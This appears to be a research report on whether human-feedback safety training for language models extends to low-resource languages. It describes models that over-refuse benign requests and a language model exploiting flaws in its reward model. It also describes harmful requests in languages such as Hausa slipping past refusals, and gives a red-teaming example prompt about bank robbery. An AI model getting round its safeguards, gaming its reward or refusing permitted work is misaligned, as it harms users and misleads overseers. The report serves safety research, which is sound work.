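# Whether safety methods that depend on human feedback can spread to AI labs worldwide

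## What do these safety methods need from human raters?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model starts out as a program that continues text. Further training makes it answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. RLHF became the best-known way of doing this after OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022. Raters are the people who judge, rank, correct or write the answers, and most are paid. A lab here means any organisation that trains or substantially retrains a language model, whatever its size or country.

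The algorithms are public, and any lab with enough computing power can run them. But labs also need human judgments, and raters can only judge answers in languages they read. Whether labs everywhere could use these methods in all the languages their users speak therefore depends heavily on what the raters do and how many are needed.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a simple example of how this training changes a model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then ran on into senators, executive orders and scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

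### From comparisons to a trained model

The lab first trains the base model on example answers so that it responds in roughly the right form. It then gives the model a prompt and samples two or more answers. A rater reads them and picks the best one, and the lab records these choices as preference data. Labs ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

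Next the lab trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers A. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 73%. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. The lab adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of each choice's probability. In the example, this negative logarithm is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a choice that the scores made unlikely changes them more.

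In the last stage the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater takes part. The lab is looking for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood at the start. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model: it averages the logarithm of how much likelier the model's answers have become. If training has made an answer 20 times likelier, that logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points.

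The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that raters compared. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, tested how soon this reliability breaks down in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained a language model against one of them and scored its answers with both. The two sets of scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, which suggests that the language model was exploiting flaws specific to that reward model.

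Their main remedy was to collect more ratings. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, they had raters compare answers from their newest models, added the new comparisons to the old ones and retrained. In a controlled test with about 44,000 comparisons on each side, raters clearly preferred the model trained on a mix of old and new comparisons to the one trained on only the oldest batch. A lab can start with somebody else's dataset, but those comparisons cover another model's answers, and the lab's own model keeps changing. The lab therefore needs a pool of raters it can call on again for a given language or subject.

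*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. DPO replaces each answer's score in the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability before training, and trains the language model directly on the pairs. A lab can then skip the reinforcement learning stage, which is expensive and often unstable, but it still needs preference data.

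RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, labs also train models against automatic checks of whether an answer is right. Some preference data comes from AI feedback, in which a model makes the judgment instead of a rater. This costs far less than human labels, which *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates at about $1.30 per example. Nobody outside the leading labs knows how much of their preference data comes from humans and how much from AI, though Lambert reports that these labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

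### Two rater teams from 2022

Most later labs followed the pattern of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits raters and sells their work to labs). For the training set, raters wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked sampled model answers to 33,000. They ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, so the total number of comparisons was about ten times the number of prompts. The final training stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

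That was enough to train an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) whose answers raters preferred to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The researchers kept the team small so they could talk with the raters constantly, and they answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a core of around 30 "select" workers. About half came from Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for a fee. A larger group of Mechanical Turk workers contributed less regularly, mostly by trying to get harmful responses from the model. The team collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, in three batches.

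| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several answers (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models after RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |

That makes roughly 162,000 comparisons. Nearly all the harmlessness data is about the first and weakest model, so fresh comparisons almost entirely benefited helpfulness.

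Both projects were small by industry standards. A university or mid-sized company could hire a few dozen steady workers, at least for a language with many educated speakers online. Finding suitable workers was harder. Anthropic tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workforce, found the quality considerably lower, and kept to US workers with a "Masters" qualification. It based this judgment on spot checks rather than a systematic study, and the conversations were presumably in English, so its experience is poor evidence of how well people abroad would rate answers in their own languages.

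### What the people do

Before rating begins, someone has to decide what a good answer is and write guidelines. This takes policy judgment, including knowledge of the law, of the users, and of when helping one person hurts another. These decisions affect how the model behaves. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. InstructGPT then followed most instructions even where harm could result, and when Ouyang and colleagues told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

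Raters who demonstrate answers write the reply that the model should have given, so they need to write well and know the subject thoroughly. Labs now need people less for this than for any of the other tasks. According to Lambert, text from stronger models has largely replaced human-written answers, except on some of the hardest problems.

Comparing answers looks easier, and mainly takes patience and a habit of checking facts. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful, but they still often preferred answers with broken web links. The reward model picks up such mistakes because it is trained to predict which answers raters would choose. The task also gets harder as models improve. Anthropic's final reward model matched the raters' choices 74% of the time on answers from the initial model, and 67% on answers from the newest ones.

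Labelling harm requires a different judgment from picking the better answer. OpenAI at first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to guess too much about how somebody might use the text. It replaced the question with narrower ones about whether the output gave harmful advice, denigrated a protected class, contained violent content, or failed to discourage self-harm. Raters need to know these categories well and apply them consistently. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were significantly more harmless than models trained on helpfulness data alone.

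In red-teaming, workers write prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. It helps if they are cunning and know how people actually talk. Anthropic suggested, for example, thanking the model for yesterday's tips on bank robbery and asking for a few more. The work can be unpleasant, so the company warned workers about upsetting content and let them switch to the helpfulness task.

The instructions told red-teamers to choose the *more* harmful of two replies, to explore how badly the model could behave. Bai and colleagues concluded that their models therefore learned what to avoid but not how to reply thoughtfully to a dangerous request. Early versions answered even slightly sensitive questions by telling the user to seek professional help. A lab that copied the task without knowing this would probably get a similarly over-cautious model.

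The last step is to check the result, ideally with people who did not help train the model. OpenAI recruited a second group of raters for this, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. However, both groups came from the same vendors, so the test shows that the model suited similar people but is weak evidence about users in general.

### Why safety labels need local knowledge

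Judging whether an answer is safe usually requires some knowledge of the place where the user lives. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of languages with little digital text and few datasets. In one of those studies, a model responding in Hausa, a major language of West Africa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. To catch that error, a rater has to read Hausa and know the products. Someone who reads a good English translation but doesn't know the products will see fluent, friendly advice and may well mark it as the better answer. The reward model would then give high scores to similar advice.

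These examples from a single model show what can go wrong, but not how often. The review also describes a related problem, in which multilingual safety systems miss some harmful content because its meaning changes in translation. A slur, a coded political threat or the street name of a drug may seem harmless when translated into English.

Even ordinary ratings depend on local knowledge. OpenAI's instructions reminded raters that "football" shouldn't mean the American game and that "the president" need not be the American one. Yet more than 96% of the data was in English. The data also included prompts in at least 20 other languages, including Swahili, Arabic and Vietnamese, and raters sometimes used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak. This is probably fine for a request to shorten an email, but a safety label based on a translation loses much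 of what the rater is there to notice.

Local knowledge matters at the other points too. Guidelines written for one country may be wrong about what is illegal or insulting in another, and a red-teamer who doesn't know how people in a city ask for a forged document can't test whether the model will help with such requests.

### What would count as spread

A safety method can reach a lab in a thin sense and still do little for that lab's users. Three tests separate the cases.

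1. The lab uses the method at all. It has preference data, from raters or some substitute, and trains its model on them.
2. The method covers the languages that the lab's users speak, so that the training changes how the model behaves in those languages and the lab has looked to see whether it did.
3. Outsiders can check that it works. They can find out who rated what, under which instructions, and can test the model for themselves.

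Even the pioneers, OpenAI and Anthropic, pass these tests only in part. Both plainly met the first in 2022. InstructGPT could follow some instructions in French and other languages, though it often replied in English, and Ouyang's team gave examples without measuring how reliably it followed them. On the third test, both companies were fairly open for their time: OpenAI published its rating instructions, and Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons. Developers have since become more secretive. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and their methods for collecting it. He adds that outsiders have few ways to check whether the instructions given to raters had their intended effect on the finished model.

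Clinical trials are a useful comparison because drug makers faced similar problems earlier. A trial needs skilled staff, a laboratory and ethical review where the patients live. Its results may not hold for populations that took no part. A regulator thousands of miles away must also be able to trust the records, which is one purpose of Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for conducting and recording trials. Trials spread to many countries that once had few people or institutions able to run them, and how this happened is well documented.

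## Does safety training in English carry over to other languages?

Labs do most of their safety training in English. How well its effects carry over to other languages determines whether a lab can rely on English-speaking raters or also needs raters for the other languages its users speak. Researchers have found a good deal of this cross-lingual transfer among languages with plenty of digital text, but much less among those with little, known as low-resource languages. Some low-resource languages, such as Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, have tens of millions of speakers each.

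### Evidence that training carries over

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, started from Aya 23 8B, an open model that covered 23 languages but had no preference training. They machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages and collected two answers to each. The first answer came from a model made by the AI company Cohere, which answered in English, and was then machine-translated. The second came from another Cohere model with better multilingual skills, which answered directly in the target language. Cohere's reward model then picked the better answer, so no human rater took part.

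The team trained Aya on different mixtures of this data and tested it in languages missing from the mixture. GPT-4 Turbo served as the AI judge, comparing the trained model's answers with the original model's and picking the better one or declaring a tie. The team also compared DPO, which used the fixed pairs, with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that used Cohere's reward model.

| Languages in the preference data | Method | Wins in other languages | Losses in other languages |
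|---|---|---|---|
| English only | DPO | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| English only | RLOO | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish, Portuguese | DPO | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish, Portuguese | RLOO | 54.9% | 35.5% |

English data alone helped a little. Spreading the same number of prompts over five languages helped much more under RLOO, raising the margin of wins over losses from 7 points to more than 19. Including all 23 languages brought no further gain on this test. This is encouraging for a lab with a small budget, since a handful of languages produced most of the gain.

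However, the experiment measured general answer quality, not safety. The translated answers lost 91% of the comparisons, so much of what Aya learned was probably to avoid stilted, translated-sounding prose. The test prompts also left out anything tied to a particular culture. Earlier training had already taught Aya all the languages that were missing from the preference data.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tested safety more directly in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They used DPO to train six open models on 24,576 English pairs, each made up of a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They gave the models about 1,000 prompts meant to draw out abuse, in 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored the continuations for toxicity. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in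 25 fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Meta's Llama 3 8B. The larger models improved less, probably because the team adjusted under 2% of their parameters to save computing power.

Li and colleagues also found part of the reason the English training carried over. A language model contains many small units, called neurons, that respond to patterns in the text and make certain words more likely. In mGPT, 36 of 196,608 neurons both responded to the toxic prompts and promoted toxic words, often in several languages. Turning these 36 down by hand lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had reduced the activity of the same neurons in every language.

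So English training should help with Hindi abuse to the extent that Hindi abuse activates the same neurons as English abuse. To estimate this overlap, the team tested how often they could match a sentence to its English translation using only mGPT's internal representations. Toxicity fell more in languages with better matching. The correlation was 0.73, which accounts for about half the variation between languages. Spanish, Dutch and their relatives did best. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech did worst, and also had the least text in mGPT's training data.

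The study could not include low-resource languages because Perspective API doesn't support them. It also tested whether models continue abusive text, which is a different skill from refusing a dangerous request. Polite instructions for making a poison, for example, may contain no toxic language.

### Translated preference data in low-resource languages

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated a set of harmful requests and gave them to GPT-4 to test whether it would refuse. In nine high-resource languages, such as Spanish and Turkish, 0% to 2% of the relevant answers were harmful. In nine low-resource languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Maori, 25% to 38% were.

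They then tested whether training data in the weaker languages would help. They translated Anthropic's public preference data from English into nine languages and trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, on the mixture. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training on example answers that usually precedes RLHF, and another with SFT followed by RLHF, using a multilingual reward model. They compared both with Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own safety-trained version. The table shows harmful answers as a share of relevant ones.

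| Model | Five high-resource languages | Five low-resource languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| After SFT on translated data | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| After RLHF on translated data | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

Without safety training, the model was almost equally unsafe in every language tested. The gap opened because safety training worked much better in English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French than in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Khalkha Mongolian and Urdu. Training still helped in the second group, where Llama 2 Chat's rate of harmful responses was 23 percentage points lower than that of the model without safety training. But Meta has not published the languages of its safety data, so it is unclear how much of this improvement transferred from English.

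The reward model caused much of the trouble with RLHF. Given two answers, it picked the preferred one 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, about the same as guessing. So in low-resource languages such as Hausa and Igbo, reinforcement learning was training the model to maximize scores that contained almost no information about safety.

Shen and colleagues blame the shortage of text in these languages during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text. Dang and colleagues suggest that poor machine translation caused earlier failures of multilingual preference training. The Llama 2 experiment can't separate these two explanations, because machine translation produced the training data, the test prompts, and the English versions of the model's answers that GPT-4 graded, with no high-quality human check. The results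 are a good reason not to rely on machine-translated English preferences, but they are much weaker evidence about preference data from raters who speak Hausa.

### The English refusal signal inside four models

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside the models for the missing transfer of safety training. They worked in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, starting from Do-Not-Answer, a set of English questions that a safe model should decline. Native speakers corrected a Google Translate version of each question to produce a literal prompt. Native speakers among the authors then wrote a localised prompt, which fit local speech and customs but kept the harmful intent. The pairs let the team compare the effect of changing the language with the effect of changing the cultural setting.

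They ran the prompts through versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5, and through AfriqueQwen, a Qwen variant for African languages. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Oppong's team took the list for the last token of the prompt, which they write as $h_k(x)$ for prompt $x$ at layer $k$. They averaged these lists over a set of prompts $X$:

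$$\mu_k(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} h_k(x)$$

The English "refusal direction" is the average for unsafe English prompts minus the average for safe ones:

$$r_k^{en} = \mu_k(U^{en}) - \mu_k(S^{en})$$

The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as being in English, and leaves the difference that goes with harm. The researchers calculated the same difference for each African language, once with literal prompts and once with localised ones. Call it $r_k^{\ell}$. The retained component is the part of the English direction that reappears in the other language:

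$$\text{Retained component} = \frac{r_k^{en} \cdot r_k^{\ell}}{r_k^{en} \cdot r_k^{en}} \times 100$$

At 100%, harmful prompts in Swahili would shift the model's internal state along the English direction as far as harmful English prompts do. Zero would mean no shift along that direction, and a negative value would mean a shift the opposite way. For literal Swahili prompts in Llama, the value was 4.73/17.32, or 27.3%. It depends on both the angle between the Swahili and English directions, which had a cosine of 0.46, and the length of the Swahili difference, which was about 0.59 times that of the English one.

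These are the retained components at layer 16 for three of the models, with the literal prompts first and the localised prompts second:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

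All of the twelve combinations except Swahili in Llama are below 10%, and half are negative for literal prompts. The native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili, which gives the measure some support.

Localising the prompts lowered the retained component for Hausa and Twi in all three models, but only by about three points at most. Nearly all the English signal was already missing with literal translations, so unfamiliar customs can't be the main reason for the loss here.

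The retained component can't establish whether these models would have given harmful answers, because a model might refuse Hausa requests through some internal pattern unrelated to the English one. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Showing cause would require an intervention, such as inserting the English signal while the model reads a Hausa prompt and checking whether it starts to refuse.

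The models' average probability of producing standard refusal phrases, in English or the local language, was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. These low averages fit the general picture of weak refusals, but Hausa had the highest refusal probability of the four languages, at nearly 4%, despite retaining almost none of the English signal. A list of stock phrases also misses refusals worded differently, and a model whose text is becoming incoherent is unlikely to produce any particular phrase.

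The text often broke down. Native speakers reported repeated prompts, sudden switches into other languages, corrupted Amharic script and, in AfriqueQwen's Twi, stray Bible verses. But Mistral complied with one harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it could evidently process the request well enough to help.

All four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. According to the paper, developers don't specifically safety-train models of this size in African languages. The findings may not hold for the largest models. They matter more to labs with modest budgets, which often adapt small open models.

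### Has the gap narrowed?

The safety gap between English and other well-resourced languages now looks small, at least in Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian across 16 policy areas. It reports how often a model avoided helping with harmful requests and how often it wrongly refused benign ones. On claude.ai, the company's consumer service, the model also receives standing safety instructions. The other columns show results without those instructions.

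| Model | Harmless response to harmful request | Same, on claude.ai | Refusal of benign request | Same, on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not available there | 0.03% | not available there |

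These figures pool the seven languages, which could hide poor results in one of them. If each language had the same number of prompts and all of Fable 5.1's failures on claude.ai were in one language, that language would have a failure rate of about 3.3%, which is still low. Without the standing instructions, the same worst case gives about 37%, so the pooled figure is much less reassuring. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from April, reports a harmless response rate of 97.84% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, with minimal differences between the same seven languages.

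All seven are major languages with a large written record. Hausa, Swahili and Amharic are not among them, and results from 2026 on low-resource languages conflict.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Koyejo (2026) tested 61 configurations of closed models from five families in ten languages and collected 1.9 million responses. Surprisingly, 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

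The study also argues that the usual measure, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, mixes up several causes. Koyejo separated them with item response theory, a statistical method best known for distinguishing a student's ability from a question's difficulty in exam scoring. Here, ability corresponds to the model's general robustness. The other terms are how hard a prompt is to handle safely in any language, how hard the language is for models to process, and an extra gap specific to that prompt in that language. The extra gap was largest for physical harms such as theft and weapons, and in lower-resource languages. Native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values, so mistranslated prompts account for part of the apparent safety gap in such tests.

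Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, found a large gap across many more languages. The study took requests that ten widely used models had handled safely in English and tried them in 78 low-resource languages. Mean rates of unsafe answers ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model, and were much higher in some language families than in others. But this design leaves out requests that a model gets wrong in English and right in Yoruba, which would count in the model's favour in a two-way comparison. A model that failed at random on 10% of requests in every language would have no language gap, but its rate would still be 10%. The pattern across language families also partly reflects garbled translations, although the differences between models remained after every control. Nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone changed the way of conditioning on English safety, so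 the results are a poor guide to which model is safest.

In a smaller test focused on West Africa, *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 harmful requests per language in January 2026. The model refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. With 14 requests, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 26 points either way, so the order of the four African languages could easily be due to chance.

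The fall from 90% is harder to attribute to chance, but the comparison with English has two problems. The English requests were blunt, while the others were framed in culturally familiar ways, so the wording changed along with the language. The software that counted refusals mostly searched for English phrases, so it could have recorded a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. Both problems probably make the gap look larger than it is.

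Earlier results look worse but are no easier to compare. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 complied with 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages and fewer than 15% in high-resource ones. Shen's rates for GPT-4 in low-resource languages were less than half that 79%, which shows how much the choice of prompts and the method of counting matter. Migone's range overlaps with Shen's, but the two studies define failure differently. There is good evidence that some closed models have improved outside English, but none yet that the gap with English has narrowed across low-resource languages in general.

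### Wrongful refusals and useless answers

The tests by Faruna and by Shen and colleagues contained only harmful requests, so they can't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones. A model that refused everything in Hausa would get a perfect score on such a test but be worthless to its users. Faruna's software also treated answers of fewer than 20 words as likely refusals, so a short, useless answer could count as safe behaviour.

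Shen's team at least counted irrelevant answers, though it left them out of its harmful rate. GPT-4 gave relevant answers to 98–100% of requests in the high-resource languages, but only 65–82% in the low-resource ones. In Igbo, 72% of answers were relevant and 38% of those were harmful, so about 27% of all requests got a harmful answer. The distinction matters when comparing models, because a newer model that is better at Igbo but no better at safety will give more relevant answers, and so more harmful ones.

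Anthropic reports refusal rates for benign requests of no more than 1.54% in any configuration, but only for the seven major languages. For Twi, Oppong and colleagues made a qualitative observation on a small set of prompts. Questions adapted from Do-Not-Answer often triggered excessively severe or unstable responses, while culturally familiar ones met with more lenient or inconsistent caution. This suggests that a model may react to a question's style as well as its content. A lab would need to test many harmless local questions to find out how often that leads to wrongful refusals.

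Language also affects behaviour that is neither harmful nor a refusal. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes an Anthropic analysis of more than 300,000 anonymised conversations, which found that the values Claude expressed differed systematically between languages and between models. The analysis's four dimensions, which include caution and warmth, capture only about 15% of the remaining variation. Still, two people writing in different languages may be treated differently even when both receive answers that pass a safety test.

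### Why the gap exists

Lemofouet and colleagues found that most studies attribute the problem to pre-training. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) notes that the languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online, and models learn mostly from online text. A model trained on little Hausa text has only weak links between Hausa words and the concepts it learned from English, so safety training that acts on those concepts will have little effect in Hausa. This explanation fits the correlation Li and colleagues found between good sentence matching and lower toxicity.

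A more direct test gives it weaker support. Shen and colleagues compared Llama 2 with ALMA, a version that had received extra pre-training on multilingual text, after putting both through the same SFT. ALMA's harmful rate was 68.2% in low-resource languages, against 70.6% for Llama 2, and 55.0% in high-resource languages, against 57.4%. The extra text therefore made the model slightly safer, by 2.4 points in both groups, but left the gap between them unchanged. Far more text in low-resource languages might help more, but this experiment doesn't show that.

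Tokenization adds to the problem. Before a model reads a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed list. Developers build this list from the text they have, so common English words usually stay whole while an Amharic word may break into many fragments. The model has to work out the meaning from these fragments to recognise a harmful request, and it must also write its answer in them. All the models that Oppong and colleagues tested often produced broken Amharic. The researchers warn that fragmentation probably distorts their internal measurements too, so for Amharic it is hard to tell whether a model's safety training failed or the model didn't understand the text.

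Later training can also undo safety that a model already has. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes an experiment in which researchers weakened safety-trained models' refusals by training them on new languages, using only harmless data. Labs that take an open model that behaves well in English and teach it their own country's language may therefore make it less safe, even if they use no harmful examples.

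The review lists a shortage of preference data from native speakers as another cause. The benefit of collecting more depends on the other causes. If a reward model can barely process Igbo, as the near-random accuracy in Shen's experiment suggests, it may learn little even from excellent Igbo ratings. If bad translation caused the low accuracy, native raters could make a large difference. None of these experiments trained a model on preferences from native raters in a low-resource language, which would be the most useful test for a lab deciding whether to hire native raters.

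Transfer can only carry over what the English training contained, so it may not prevent harms that are specific to a place. Comparisons by American raters presumably include nothing about the toxic local products that a model recommended in Hausa, so even perfect transfer from English would not have prevented that advice. Standard tests also tend to miss such failures, because most are translations of English questions. Lemofouet and colleagues found only a few safety benchmarks for African languages, including LSR and UbuntuGuard, which tests models against written policies.

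## Can a lab make its model safe in a new language with few native raters?

Researchers have developed several ways to improve a model's safety in a language without collecting large amounts of preference data from native speakers. Some still need native speakers to write prompts or check data, but the newest need almost no work from them. Most require the lab to already have a model that reliably refuses harmful requests in English.

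### Native speakers write the harmful prompts

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) reports an early attempt by Cohere's research group to collect data from native speakers of many languages. The group paid native speakers to write harmful prompts in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino. The resulting Aya red-teaming dataset has 7,419 prompts, roughly 900 per language. The speakers also translated each prompt into English, named the type of harm, and marked it as global or local.

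People anywhere can recognise a global harm, such as a question about methods of suicide, but they need to know a culture or its history to understand a local harm. For example, one Filipino prompt asked why the Badjao shouldn't be educated, which is harmful because the Philippine education system has left out the Badjao, an indigenous group. About a third of the prompts involved local harms, from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

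This was too little data for training, so the team used AI to generate more. They took 100 prompts per language, half of them local, and had Cohere's Command R+ write variations. Two models answered each variation, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. The native speakers supplied the original prompts but did not judge any of these answers. The team then trained Aya 23 8B in six of the languages with SFT and then DPO, using data that included about 15% safety examples. The table shows how often the trained model gave harmful answers to the human-written prompts, as judged by GPT-4.

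| Safety prompts used in training | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

The reported reductions imply rates of about 26% and 36% before training. Surprisingly, local prompts alone gave the best results for both kinds of harm. If this holds more widely, a lab that can afford only a few native prompts should buy local ones. But the result comes from one model, and the advantage was much smaller with SFT alone. In French, local harms increased after training on both kinds of prompt.

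### Translating and adapting English data

Translating existing data takes less work from native speakers, but bad translations can spoil it. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which Paul and colleagues (2025) translated English preference data with Llama 3.1 405B. Llama preserved the code, formulas and web addresses that standard translation software corrupts. The team discarded translations with low quality scores, then trained a model with SFT and DPO. Training on 40,000 filtered examples worked as well as or better than training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. As the review describes it, the pipeline has no step for native raters. The result concerns alignment in general, so it doesn't show how many examples a lab needs to make a model safe.

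Joshi and colleagues went further with *CultureGuard* (2025), which adapts the examples to the local culture. The process has four stages:

1. A language model generates culturally adapted safety examples in the target language.
2. A safety classifier filters them.
3. Native speakers validate the data.
4. The lab uses the data to train a guard model, a separate classifier that flags harmful requests or answers.

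The *CultureGuard* dataset contains 386,661 samples in nine languages, including English, Hindi and Thai. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the resulting guard model beat models trained on plain translations in non-English tests, and also worked in languages missing from its training data. *CultureGuard* adapted the examples in its English source dataset but kept the risk categories, which define what counts as harm.

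A guard model suits a small lab because it can screen an existing model's requests and answers without retraining that model. Some teams build guard models for one region. SEALGuard, for Southeast Asia, was trained on 266,000 prompts in nine languages, some locally sourced and some translated. The review reports a defence success rate 48% higher than Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. LionGuard 2 covers Singapore, including Singlish, the local English mixed with words from other languages. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks, but naively translated training data made it worse.

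Yet the review also cites work by Bell and colleagues (2025) which found that, for most low-resource languages, translating a text into English and running an English toxicity classifier worked better than using a multilingual classifier. These results may be compatible. An English classifier may still work on a rough translation, while a classifier trained on rough translations may learn patterns from language that nobody speaks. Translating into English is therefore a reasonable stopgap for detecting general abuse, but not for detecting local harms that are lost in translation.

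Another obstacle to translating safety data is that language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) avoids this with templates. A model replaces the words that make an English prompt harmful with labelled slots, such as "illicit substance". The resulting template is harmless enough to translate. The model then fills the slots in the target language with harmful terms, or with names from a "cultural card", which lists local groups, organisations, events and institutions. Filling the same slots with harmless words produces a matching benign prompt, which can be used to test whether a model refuses harmless requests.

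The resulting dataset, MSafeTemp, has training prompts in 44 languages and test prompts in 60. Models wrote and checked the cultural cards, except for some early work on languages the authors knew. The next table compares three open models before and after SFT and DPO on this data.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals of matching benign prompts | Score on a maths test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
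| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |

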